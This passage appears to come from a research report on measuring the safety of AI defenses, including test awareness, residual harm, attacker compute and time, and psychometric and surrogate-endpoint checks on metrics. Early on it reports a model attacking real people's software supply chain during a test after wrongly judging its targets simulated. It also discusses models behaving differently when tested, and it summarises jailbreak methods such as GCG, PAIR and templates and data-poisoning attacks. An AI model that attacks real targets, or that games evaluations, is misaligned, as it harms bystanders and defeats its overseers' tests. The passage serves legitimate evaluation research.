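Awareness of being tested doesn't always affect a model's behavior much. The experiments cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* had mixed results. Adding or removing remarks about a test had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Changing models' awareness through their activations did shift safety-related behavior, but the size and even the direction of the shift varied between models. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous remarks about testing with more refusals and higher safety scores. This link can arise even if awareness has no effect, because an obviously harmful request is both easier to refuse and more likely to look like a test.

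Awareness of being tested may even make misconduct more likely, if a model concludes that nothing it does has real consequences. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. An evaluator who discarded every run with signs of awareness would have lost this evidence.

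When misconduct falls, it is therefore a mistake either to assume that test awareness explains the fall or to ignore that possibility. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

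### Comparisons that can separate the two

The most direct approach is to test the model with its awareness changed, both before and after the training. If researchers could suppress awareness completely in the invented example, the misconduct rate would be 20% before training, 20% after training A and 4% after training B. If they tested only the trained model, a rise in misconduct when awareness was suppressed would show that awareness matters, but not whether the training had any effect without it.

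Suppressing recognition is harder than deleting remarks from the model's reasoning, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Asking the model afterwards doesn't show whether it had recognized the test, since it may work out the answer only when asked. Researchers have trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) when it thinks it is being tested and to leave them out otherwise. The hints reveal recognition that the reasoning doesn't mention. Changing the model's activations to make the situation seem more like ordinary use reduced the hints, which is some evidence that this method reduces recognition itself. But the change could also affect refusals directly, so a careful experiment would also apply it to requests where awareness of being tested shouldn't matter.

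Evaluators can also make the test more realistic without changing the model. AISI has built a test environment that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. If a trained model's advantage comes mainly from recognizing tests, it should shrink as the tests become harder to recognize. An advantage that stays the same size makes that explanation less likely.

Comparisons between a model's behavior in tests and in real use are clearer if the tasks stay the same. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) takes tasks from real use and runs them in a test environment, which helps show whether models recognize a test from the task or from the environment. The study measures awareness of being tested, but the same design could measure misconduct. An evaluator would compare misconduct on the same tasks in real use and in the test environment, before and after the training. If misconduct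 fell only in the test environment, the training would have done little for users.

These checks matter less for some interventions. An input filter that reads one request at a time makes the same decision about the same text in a test and in real use, even if the model behind it detects the test. If a filter and a training method both reduce misconduct to 2% in a test, the training result has an extra uncertainty, because the trained model may have detected the test and behaved differently. The filter's result may also not hold in real use if its developers trained it on prompts like those in the test.

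Behavior can also depend on a test without the model knowing it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes incidental dependence, in which a model has overfitted to regular features of its tests, from strategic dependence, in which it uses those features to pursue different aims in different settings. Sonnet 4.5's results could reflect incidental dependence, because it had been trained on honeypots and behaved worse in unfamiliar situations. More varied tests can expose incidental dependence. They offer less protection against strategic dependence, which no finite set of tests can rule out, because a model that misbehaved only in response to a cue absent from the tests would pass them all.

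## Can remaining harm or attacker effort serve as a common scale?

Refusal rates, block rates and readings of a model's activations each measure one way of preventing harm. To compare a filter with a weight edit, an evaluator needs a quantity that applies to both. Two candidates are the amount of harmful help the deployed system still gives and the effort an attacker needs to get it.

### Harm that gets out of the system

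A deployed system includes the model, its filters, any fallback model and the software that carries out actions. Its remaining harm, H, is the true attack success rate α defined earlier, judged on the final output the user receives or the action the system takes. Refusals, blank replies, gibberish and safe partial answers count as zero harm, so H is defined for every intervention. H is 10% for all four systems in the invented example.

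Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that tests of a model are not enough to support claims about a deployed system. *False Floors* (2026) gives an example, using systems in which a controller sends flagged requests to a fallback model. Attacks adapted only to the main model did less harm overall than a single fixed jailbreak template. This was entirely because one fallback model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was vulnerable to the fixed template and to no other. Without that fallback, the adapted attacks did more harm. Counting flagged requests would not have revealed this, because the harm depended on which model answered them.

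Outsiders often can't tell whether a published test describes the product they use. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 companies that develop or host models. None documented enough to connect a published safety evaluation to the system users reach.

Some of the remaining harm may also make little difference, because the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) therefore measures misuse uplift, which is

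uplift = r_strong − r_weak.

Here r_strong is the share of malicious tasks that a capable model with safeguards completes accurately under attack, and r_weak is the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes when asked directly. If the rates are 30% and 25%, the uplift is 5 points. Because only accurate completions count, a defense like Fool's Gold gets credit for wrong answers. But if someone releases a better model without safeguards that completes 29% of the tasks, the uplift falls to 1 point, although the capable model's safeguards are no better.

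Zero harm may not be a realistic target for a product that is both useful and open to everyone. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* considers systems that decide whether to help using evidence that an attacker can copy, which would include an unverified claim to be a researcher. In the worst case, such a system can't keep its useful answers without giving attackers some minimum amount of help. A very low H could therefore mean that the system withholds a lot of useful help, so H should be reported with a measure of usefulness.

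A measurement of zero remaining harm also covers only the harms that were tested. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes this point about deception detectors, arguing that past successes are not enough to show that a detector covers unanticipated forms of deception.

### Comparing each defense with its own undefended model

Remaining harm describes a product as a whole, but it doesn't show how much any one intervention contributed. To measure that, evaluators need to test the product without the intervention too, as in the earlier filter experiments. This comparison is difficult when interventions act at different stages, because the models may differ before anyone adds a defense.

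Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, faced this problem with poisoned training data. In their experiments, an attacker plants misleading pairs of images and text in the data, so that the trained model makes a chosen mistake. TraceGuard removes suspicious pairs before training. Other defenses change the training process or repair the finished model. The researchers compared each defended model with a matched undefended one and reported how far the attack's success fell and how much performance on clean inputs changed. The results for two of the 19 attack configurations were:

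| Attack | Defense | Attack reduction | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Poison | TraceGuard | 19.8 points | −0.5 points |
| MM-Poison | RoCLIP, which re-pairs images and text during training | 20.8 points | −59.0 points |
| MP-Nav | TraceGuard | 93.7 points | −14.2 points |
| MP-Nav | RobustIT | 94.3 points | −36.8 points |

TraceGuard comes second on attack reduction in both tests, but by less than a point, and it does much less damage to the model.

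The matched comparison also shows a failure that the filter's own metric does not show. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned pairs in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, yet the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, the few poisoned pairs that TraceGuard failed to detect were enough to keep the success rate at 79%, while removing all the poisoned pairs lowered it to under 2%.

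Li and colleagues also tested whether TraceGuard worked only because it removed data. For one attack, they removed the same number of pairs at random, and the attack still succeeded more than 87% of the time, compared with about 4% after TraceGuard. Unlike an undefended model, this second baseline controls for the amount of data removed.

If an attack almost never succeeds without a defense, the defense can't show much improvement. The attack CorruptEncoder succeeded only 0.02% of the time on the undefended model, so Li and colleagues don't count its low success rate after filtering as evidence for TraceGuard. Tests of language models have the same problem. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which adapts the software around an agent to make it safer, reports no successful attacks for 28 of 53 risk types, but seven of those had none without the defense either. In *False Floors*, only 70 of 130 defended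 test runs could have shown a reduction. Of the other 60, 30 had no matching undefended runs, and 30 paired a model with an attack that had never succeeded on it without a defense.

Attack reduction is the wrong measure for choosing between products. If one defense lowers a model's attack success rate from 60% to 10% and another lowers a different model's from 12% to 5%, the first defense achieves a much larger reduction, but the second product is safer. Measuring the reduction also requires a matched undefended model, which may not be available. Turning off a filter is easy, but if developers included safety data throughout training, they would have to train the whole model again without it to get a proper match.

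### Attacks measured in computing power

Remaining harm doesn't measure how hard an attacker had to work. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked for a defamatory article. One writes it on the first attempt, and the other refuses nine times before writing it on the tenth. With a limit of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%.

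Most public scores still have this limitation. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results for new models, reports the chance that a single attack on a model's chemical-weapons safeguards succeeds. In November 2026 this was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If every request had the same chance and the attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on Gemini and 50 on Astra for an even chance of success. The published rates don't show whether either assumption holds.

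Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations that a computer performs when it runs a model. Generating or reading L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NL of them. For an attack limited to λ steps and tested on n requests, the risk is

R(λ) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[attack i succeeds within λ steps],

and the average computation per request is

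C(λ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ c(t), for t from 1 to min(λ, tᵢ),

where c(t) is the cost of step t and tᵢ is the step at which attack i succeeds (or λ if it doesn't). Plotting R against C for increasing values of λ gives a risk-compute curve. The compute to 50% risk is the first point at which at least half of the attacks have succeeded:

C₅₀ = min C(λ), over all λ with R(λ) ≥ 0.5.

If the attack never reaches 50% within the limit, C₅₀ is infinite.

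The researchers ran three attacks on ten open models, with up to ten steps per request. GCG uses the model's gradients to optimize a string added to the prompt. PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and JailBroken picks from eight fixed templates. The table shows C₅₀ in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs) for six of the models, with the attack success rate after ten steps in brackets.

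| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base model | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Tulu 3, after training on example replies | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, after final reinforcement learning | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | never (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

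The Tulu models were hardest to attack after the first stage of training, and the later stages undid part of that protection. Attack success rates alone show much the same pattern. Measuring compute adds more for Qwen3-4B, where the extra safety training made PAIR need about 43% more compute but also made GCG feasible. An attacker who can choose would use the templates, which need the least compute, and that amount rose only from 21 to 25 TFLOPs. An average over the three attacks would hide how small this increase was. The safety-trained model's C₅₀ with the templates also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm.

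C₅₀ can't distinguish between two attacks when it is infinite for both. Neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50% on Tulu 3 after its first training stage, but by another of the paper's metrics, PAIR gained about seven times as much risk per unit of computation as GCG did.

### What computing power leaves out

The comparison between small and large models is less convincing. Among the Qwen2.5 models, GCG's C₅₀ was 20 times as high for the 7B model as for the 0.5B model, while JailBroken's was only 2.8 times as high. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against GCG and poorly against templates. But the 7B model has about 15 times as many parameters, and each GCG step runs the target more than a hundred times, so each step takes far more compute even if the larger model is no harder to jailbreak.

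With JailBroken, one step costs

c = 2 · N_target · L_reply + 2 · N_judge · L_judge.

The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads more text than the target writes, so it accounts for nearly all of the compute used to attack the 0.5B model. The judge's compute doesn't grow with the size of the target. Much of the contrast between 20 and 2.8 therefore comes from what the formula counts. The success rates suggest a smaller difference in resistance. From the smallest model to the largest, GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73% and JailBroken's from 99% to 94%.

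Filters would distort this measure even more. If a filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, the model does no computation, so the failed attempt would count as less effort than one that ends in a written refusal. Adding a filter could even lower the measured effort of an attack while making it take slightly more attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that FLOPs may not reflect an attacker's real constraints, and they didn't test attacks adapted to a defense.

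Measuring attacker effort in computing power also leaves out expertise, delay and the risk of losing an account. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that has Claude assess a conversation for misuse after it has replied. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, at a false positive rate of 1%. The assessment comes too late to change the reply, so it affects neither H nor the computation needed to get a single harmful answer.

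But it could matter a lot over a longer period. Suppose a provider detects half of all harmful conversations and immediately bans the accounts. An account would then get an average of 1/0.5 = 2 harmful answers, including the one that triggers the ban. Someone who wanted 100 harmful answers would need about 50 accounts, instead of the one they would need without bans.

Other metrics replace FLOPs with queries or money. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort spent on each request, b, by the attack success rate to get the cost per success, and then compares it with the cost for the undefended model:

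cost per success = b / ASR,
robustness index = cost per success with the defense / cost per success without it.

Effort per success is undefined when no attack succeeds, and it also depends on when the evaluator gives up. Suppose half of the requests succeed on the first attempt and the others never do. With a limit of 10 attempts, the average effort is 5.5 attempts per request, so the effort per success is 5.5/0.5 = 11. With a limit of 100, it is 50.5/0.5 = 101. The defense appears to take about nine times as much effort to defeat only because the evaluator kept trying requests that would never succeed. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) avoids dividing by zero by giving failed attacks a score of zero and successful ones less credit the more steps they took, but the evaluator has to choose how quickly the credit falls.

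*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend before finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least a set share of the requests in a domain. Where testing found none, it reports with 95% confidence that finding one would cost at least $14,200, if one exists. This lower bound is more informative than an infinite cost, but two models that both reach it could differ greatly in how much a jailbreak would cost to find. The estimate assumes the attacker works through a pool of candidate jailbreaks, so an attacker with a better idea could spend less.

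### One-time costs and costs per request

Even with a perfect unit of effort, a single number may not be enough. Some costs come once and others come with every request. If F is the one-time cost and c the cost per request, the total for n requests is

total cost = F + cn.

In an invented example, removing a safeguard from an open-weight model takes an attacker 300 units of effort, after which harmful requests take no extra effort. Getting past a filter on a hosted model takes 2 units per request. The total effort is the same for both at 150 requests, since 2 × 150 = 300.

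| Harmful requests | Cost of removing the safeguard | Cost of getting past the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 20 |
| 150 | 300 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 2,000 |

The safeguard in the weights is the greater obstacle for someone with ten requests, and the filter is the greater obstacle for someone with a thousand. A ranking by effort therefore needs an assumption about volume. If both defenses have one-time and per-request costs, the break-even point is

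n = (F_A − F_B) / (c_B − c_A),

provided that the defense with the higher one-time cost has the lower cost per request.

Sharing a modified model can change the result again. Suppose ten people each want 20 harmful answers. Getting past the filter would take them 400 units of effort in total. Removing the safeguard would take 3,000 units if each person did it separately, but only 300 if one person did it and shared the modified model. The tampering tests discussed earlier usually don't measure how many people will benefit from a modified model.

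This type of attacker effort is relevant to more than refusal training. In October 2026, AISI reported on protein models whose developers had filtered the training data as a safeguard. The filtering was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Someone who restored the missing ability by fine-tuning would do that work once and could then use the model as often as they liked.

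A jailbreak that keeps working can also turn effort required for every request into effort required only once. *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so later users didn't have to find one themselves. The provider of a hosted model can fix the filter, which forces attackers to search again, but no one can do this for copies that people have already downloaded. An evaluation of a filter should therefore include how quickly the provider repairs it, which a test on a single day can't measure.

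### From effort to real-world harm

AISI measures effort in expert time. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a metric that recorded only whether one exists would score them all the same. But the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives a range from about 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models from different companies. It also warns that some kinds of harmful request are much easier to get answered than others, so a single time can't describe a whole model.

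Expert time has a clear advantage over computing power as a common unit because refusals, filters and account bans can all delay an attacker, even though they work differently. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses such delays in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's main claim is that, with the safeguards in place, the expected large-scale harm from an AI assistant stays below a chosen threshold.

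To support this claim, experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, acting as attackers, then tries to get the requests answered. For each member, the developer draws a curve of the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. The developer then adjusts the curves for safeguards tested separately, such as account bans, and extends them into a smooth trend. The adjustment counts a ban as extra time, although a ban never changes a reply.

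The result goes into an "uplift model", which estimates how far the safeguards deter real attempts at misuse. As AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains, the model also needs tests of the AI system's dangerous capabilities and an analysis of who might misuse it and how. A much simpler version shows how the pieces fit together:

expected harm = N · q(t) · p · D,

where N is the number of people who would attempt the misuse in a year, t is the time the safeguards force them to spend, q(t) is the share who persist that long, p is the chance that they then cause harm, and D is the average damage. A filter that raises t and data filtering that lowers p can both reduce the expected harm, so in principle the formula can compare them.

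The comparison depends on q. Suppose N is 1,000, p is 1% and the red team needed ten hours. If 1% of people would persist for ten hours, the expected number of harmful events is 1,000 · 0.01 · 0.01 = 0.1 a year. If 20% would, it is 2 a year, so the same red-team result could fall on either side of a threshold. Experiments can narrow the uncertainty about t, but serious attackers are rare and try not to be noticed, so there is little data on q. N is also uncertain, and estimates of p and D may depend on events that have never happened.

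The adjustments introduce further uncertainty. AISI suggests testing components separately and combining the results, because testing every safeguard at once is often impractical. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, described earlier, showed that separate tests can poorly predict how the assembled system performs. The red team must also be able to recognize wrong answers, or a defense like Fool's Gold would appear to cause no delay.

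AISI describes its safety case as one possible approach and recommends updating it during deployment, using continued testing or rewards for reporting jailbreaks. This can quickly replace an outdated estimate of t, but it does less for the other assumptions, which can change even if the AI system doesn't. For example, if some other step towards causing harm became easier, p would rise, and a safeguard that still took ten hours to evade could stop meeting the threshold.

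## How can one test whether a metric keeps its meaning across interventions?

Remaining harm and attacker effort apply to every intervention, but an evaluator has to estimate them with a judge, a red team or some other instrument that may work better on one intervention than on another. Psychologists face the same problem when they give one test to different groups of people, and medical researchers face it when they use a laboratory measurement to predict whether a drug will help patients. Both fields have checks that could also be used on safety metrics.

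### Equal harm, equal scores

Psychologists ask whether people with the same underlying trait get the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. This property is measurement invariance. The psychometrician William Meredith defined it in 1993, and *Position*, a critique of giving AI models psychological tests made for people, restates his definition. For a safety metric it becomes

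P(score | θ, g) = P(score | θ),

where θ is the true value of the safety quantity of interest and g is the class of intervention. Once you know how much harm a system does, learning that it uses a filter should tell you nothing more about its score.

For a judge that marks single replies as harmful or harmless, θ is 1 or 0. The equation then requires the judge to have the same true positive rate and false positive rate for every class of intervention.

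Weaker forms of invariance also exist. *Position* models the score on one test question as

X = a + λξ + ε,

where ξ is the trait, λ is how strongly the score responds to it, a is a constant and ε is noise. "Metric invariance" requires only that λ be the same in every group. The earlier judge-error formula has this form, with the false positive rate as a and the true positive rate minus the false positive rate as λ. Systems A and B in that example shared a λ of 0.60 but had different constants, so comparing their attack success rates (ASRs) was misleading. Comparing improvements would have been fine. If new versions of A and B each cut the true rate by 10 points and the judge's error rates didn't change, both ASRs would fall by 6 points.

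*Position* calls measurement invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between groups. It isn't sufficient, because a metric that scored every system 50% would satisfy the equation. A useful metric must also vary with θ.

### Why the scores alone can't settle it

Suppose a filtered model has an ASR of 10% and a model with edited weights has one of 30%. The edited model may do more harm, or the judge may misread its replies. If the average score for class g is

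E(score) = a_g + b_g · θ_g,

then raising θ_g by c and lowering a_g by b_g · c leaves the score unchanged. No number of extra test prompts can separate the two explanations.

Evidence about θ therefore has to come from outside the metric, such as from expert labels, verified answers or a system built to have a known true value. A second metric with the same flaw doesn't help. For example, two phrase lists would both count a filter's blank replies as harmful, so their agreement would not be evidence of harm.

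### Finding questions that behave differently

A test question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to jailbreak prompts. They gave 315 prompts in ten languages to 16 models, ran most of the models at several randomness settings, and collected 1.9 million replies.

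They model the probability that model j replies safely to prompt i in language L as

P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ_j is the model's general safety, and δ_jL adjusts it for the language. The term β_i is the prompt's difficulty in English, and γ_L is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt. The DIF term, τ_iL, is the extra difficulty specific to this prompt in this language. The factor α_i controls how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. With α_i = 1, a model whose safety exceeds the difficulty by 1 replies safely 73% of the time, and a τ_iL of 1 lowers that to 50%.

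The data can't determine γ_L and τ_iL without a further assumption, because adding 1 to γ_L and subtracting 1 from every τ_iL in that language gives the same predictions. Anchor prompts, which should be about equally hard in every language, fix the scale. To choose them, Zhang and colleagues dropped prompts with a safety rate below 5% or above 95%. They then used a standard DIF statistic to compare each remaining prompt in English with its versions in the other languages, and kept the 40 prompts with the smallest average difference. Their model pulls τ_iL for these prompts strongly towards zero but doesn't force it to be zero.

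The method did find faulty prompts. Six of those with the largest gaps were severely mistranslated, including one in which "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers also examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. Some gaps may come from the judging, since automated judges disagreed on 17.7% of the 100 prompts with the largest gaps, compared with 9.8% of the rest.

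DIF shows that a question behaves differently between groups, but not which group it measures correctly. When Zhang and colleagues used each of the other languages as the reference instead of English, the ranking of models stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.88. The lists of the 100 most biased prompts changed much more. On average, two lists shared only 38% of their combined entries.

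### If the groups were interventions

In a study of interventions, the test-takers would be whole systems, grouped by intervention, such as refusal training, filters or weight edits. DIF analysis should be good at finding a few odd prompts. The moderation tool described earlier flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. If that tool were the judge, a model that refuses would look unusually unsafe on weapons prompts compared with a filter that returns blank replies, even if both were equally safe.

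The analysis would be much worse at finding an error that affects most prompts in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested their choice of anchors on simulated data, where they knew which prompts differed between languages. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that differed between languages and were therefore unsuitable.

| Prompts that differ between languages | Anchors chosen at random | Chosen by the method, differences in both directions | Chosen by the method, all differences in one direction |
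|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | about 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% |

When half of the prompts shifted in one direction, the method did worse than chance because it used the shifted prompts as its standard. A phrase list that counts blank replies as harmful causes this kind of shift on every prompt that a filter blocks. Anchors for interventions would therefore have to be prompts for which experts had checked each kind of system's replies.

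Interventions are also supposed to change θ, whereas translating a prompt is not meant to make the model safer. If filtered systems score better on every prompt, the filters may have made them safer or the metric may be biased in their favor, and a general group term like γ_L would combine the two effects.

Leaving out missing replies can also distort a safety metric. The judge in the language study gave a special score to irrelevant, incoherent or missing replies, and the analysis excluded them as if they had occurred at random. This hardly mattered because only 0.7% of replies were invalid. But if a filter returned 90 blank replies and let through 10 harmful ones, excluding the blanks would give a safety rate of 0 out of 10.

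Zhang and colleagues also checked whether Grok models seemed safe in some languages only because they hadn't understood the prompt. They found signs of this in 2.2% of cases. A study of weight edits would need a similar check, since a model damaged by the edits may also seem safe only because it can't help.

### Bone density and broken bones

Drug trials often can't wait for the outcome that patients care about, so researchers use a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, to predict it. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a valid surrogate. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates, explains that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The key condition is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. Leaving aside the timing of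 events, this means

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. The surrogate must also predict the outcome.

Prentice's condition resembles measurement invariance with the score and the truth swapped, but a metric can satisfy one and fail the other. Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on two systems, so measurement invariance holds. If half of the first system's replies are harmful, a flag is correct 0.45/(0.45 + 0.025) ≈ 95% of the time. If only 1% of the second system's replies are harmful, a flag is correct 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 15% of the time. Prentice's condition fails because the chance that a flagged reply is harmful depends on the system. Someone comparing rates of harm can correct for the judge's errors, but someone who wants to ban users after a single flag can't treat flags from the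 two systems alike.

Few surrogates could fully meet the criterion. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls its main requirement very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes it as conceptually important but of limited practical use. Osteoporosis treatments show why the criterion still matters.

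*Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, by Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues, describes a four-year trial in which 202 women took either sodium fluoride or a placebo. Fluoride substantially increased bone density in the lower spine, but it didn't reduce spinal fractures, and it increased fractures elsewhere. The Cochrane review *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density at the lumbar spine* came to the same conclusions. A likely explanation is that the new bone was weaker than normal bone.

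For many other drugs, bone density is a good guide to fracture risk. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in hip density with changes in fracture risk. Across 14 trials with measurements at 24 months, the change in density accounted for 73% of the variation in how much the drugs reduced spinal fractures. In the 12 trials of drugs that slow the breakdown of bone, it accounted for 78%.

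The researchers conclude that density predicts protection from fractures regardless of how a drug works, but only two of the 14 trials tested other kinds of drug, too few to analyze separately, and none tested fluoride. The FDA (2025), the US drug regulator, has since accepted hip density as a validated surrogate in trials for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. *Proxy Praxis*, an article from the US think tank IFP, reports that approval took nine years.

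Regulators don't assume a surrogate works for every treatment. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists a drug mechanism next to each surrogate. It marks blood pressure as "mechanism agnostic" for treating hypertension, but lists amyloid plaque reduction in Alzheimer's disease only for monoclonal antibodies. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* also advises researchers to specify the class of intervention for which a surrogate is reasonable. A safety benchmark could list the interventions for which there is good evidence that each metric works. The entry for phrase matching, for example, might list only refusal training.

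Researchers could also apply the bone-density study's method to safety metrics. They could test many interventions, plot the fall in an easily computed metric against the fall in harm confirmed by experts, and check whether filters and weight edits lie on the same line. They could then estimate how much the metric must improve to predict a reduction in harm. In the study by Vilaca and colleagues, a drug had to raise hip density by 1.43 percentage points more than a placebo for researchers to predict a significant reduction in spinal fractures. A new kind of intervention would still need its own comparison with expert labels, because it could improve the metric without reducing harm, as fluoride raised bone density without reliably reducing fractures.

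A surrogate can also miss harm that a treatment causes through another mechanism. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* gives the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that lowered blood sugar but increased hospital stays for heart failure. Similarly, some of the false answers that *Fool's Gold* produces could increase the danger.

### A causal test for unlearning metrics

For unlearning, the hidden quantity is the knowledge left in the model. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, represent the problem with a causal diagram:

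knowledge → metric
knowledge → behavior
attack → surface behavior → behavior

An attack such as a jailbreak changes the model's behavior but not its knowledge, so a good metric should measure that knowledge and give the same result with or without the attack.

Nobody can observe the knowledge directly, so the researchers calculated each metric before and after four kinds of attack. They used jailbreak prompts, decoded the model's intermediate values, retrained the model on a few examples, and replaced 5% of the tokens in the test text with random ones. They did this for two models, three amounts of data to forget, and four unlearning methods.

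The scores may change after an attack, but the researchers want the old and new scores to have a linear relationship, measured by correlation, so that the models stay in the same order. Of the five metrics they considered, Extraction Strength was the most reliable overall, and ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, was the least reliable after retraining. Extraction Strength also did best in a later test on OpenUnlearning's model pools, which makes the result more credible.

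A high correlation between scores before and after an attack doesn't guarantee that the metric measured forgetting accurately. If an attack raises three models' scores from 0, 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the correlation is a perfect 1. But the model that seemed to have forgotten everything now scores 0.5, so the metric ranked the models consistently while greatly overstating how much they had forgotten.

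Retraining is also a questionable test because it may put knowledge back into the model instead of only changing its surface behavior. Wang and colleagues consider jailbreaks and decoding more important. All four unlearning methods work by fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how the metrics behave when the intervention is a filter. If a filter blocked every question before and after the attack, Extraction Strength would be zero both times, and the correlation would be undefined.

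The study also shows how a broken model can look like a success. After gradient ascent, Extraction Strength was near zero on the data to forget, which is the ideal result. But it was also near zero on the data to keep, because the model had become useless. To compare methods fairly, the researchers mixed the weights from before and after unlearning,

w = (1 − m) · w_before + m · w_after,

and used the largest m that preserved at least 90% or 95% of the original score on other data, depending on the model.

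This changed the results substantially. When Llama 2 7B had to forget 5% of the TOFU data, its Extraction Strength on that data was 0.77 before unlearning. After gradient ascent and mixing, it was still 0.70, so nearly all of the apparent forgetting had come from damage to the model. NPO, a gentler method, scored 0.11 after the same adjustment. But the adjustment only works if the intervention changes the weights. For a filter, w_before and w_after are identical, so mixing them does nothing.

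### Reference systems with known answers

The model ruined by gradient ascent was informative because its condition was obvious. Evaluators can build such cases on purpose and run a metric on them before using it to compare real defenses. *Position* describes two precedents. Researchers trusted a method for mapping which parts of an image influenced a classifier because the maps looked plausible, until others got similar maps from networks with random weights. And a language model that picks the same option for every question on a personality test can score close to the human average, because some of the questions are worded in reverse.

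A set of reference systems for safety metrics should include at least these seven:

- a model without safeguards, to check that the metric can detect harm at all
- a model that always refuses
- a system that returns nothing
- a model that produces gibberish
- a model that gives fluent but wrong answers
- a keyword filter in front of the model without safeguards
- a model retrained without the hazardous data

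In this illustrative example, each system receives 100 hazardous requests, and θ is the share of requests that get working harmful help. The metric is the average StrongREJECT score, which combines refusal, convincingness and specificity. The keyword filter recognizes 60 requests and returns a blank reply to each. The retrained model writes fairly convincing answers that don't work, and the grader gives them 4 out of 5 for convincingness and 3 out of 5 for specificity. Some evaluation code drops blank replies, and the last column shows the effect of doing so.

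| Reference system | True value (θ) | StrongREJECT score | Score if the code drops blank replies |
|---|---|---|---|
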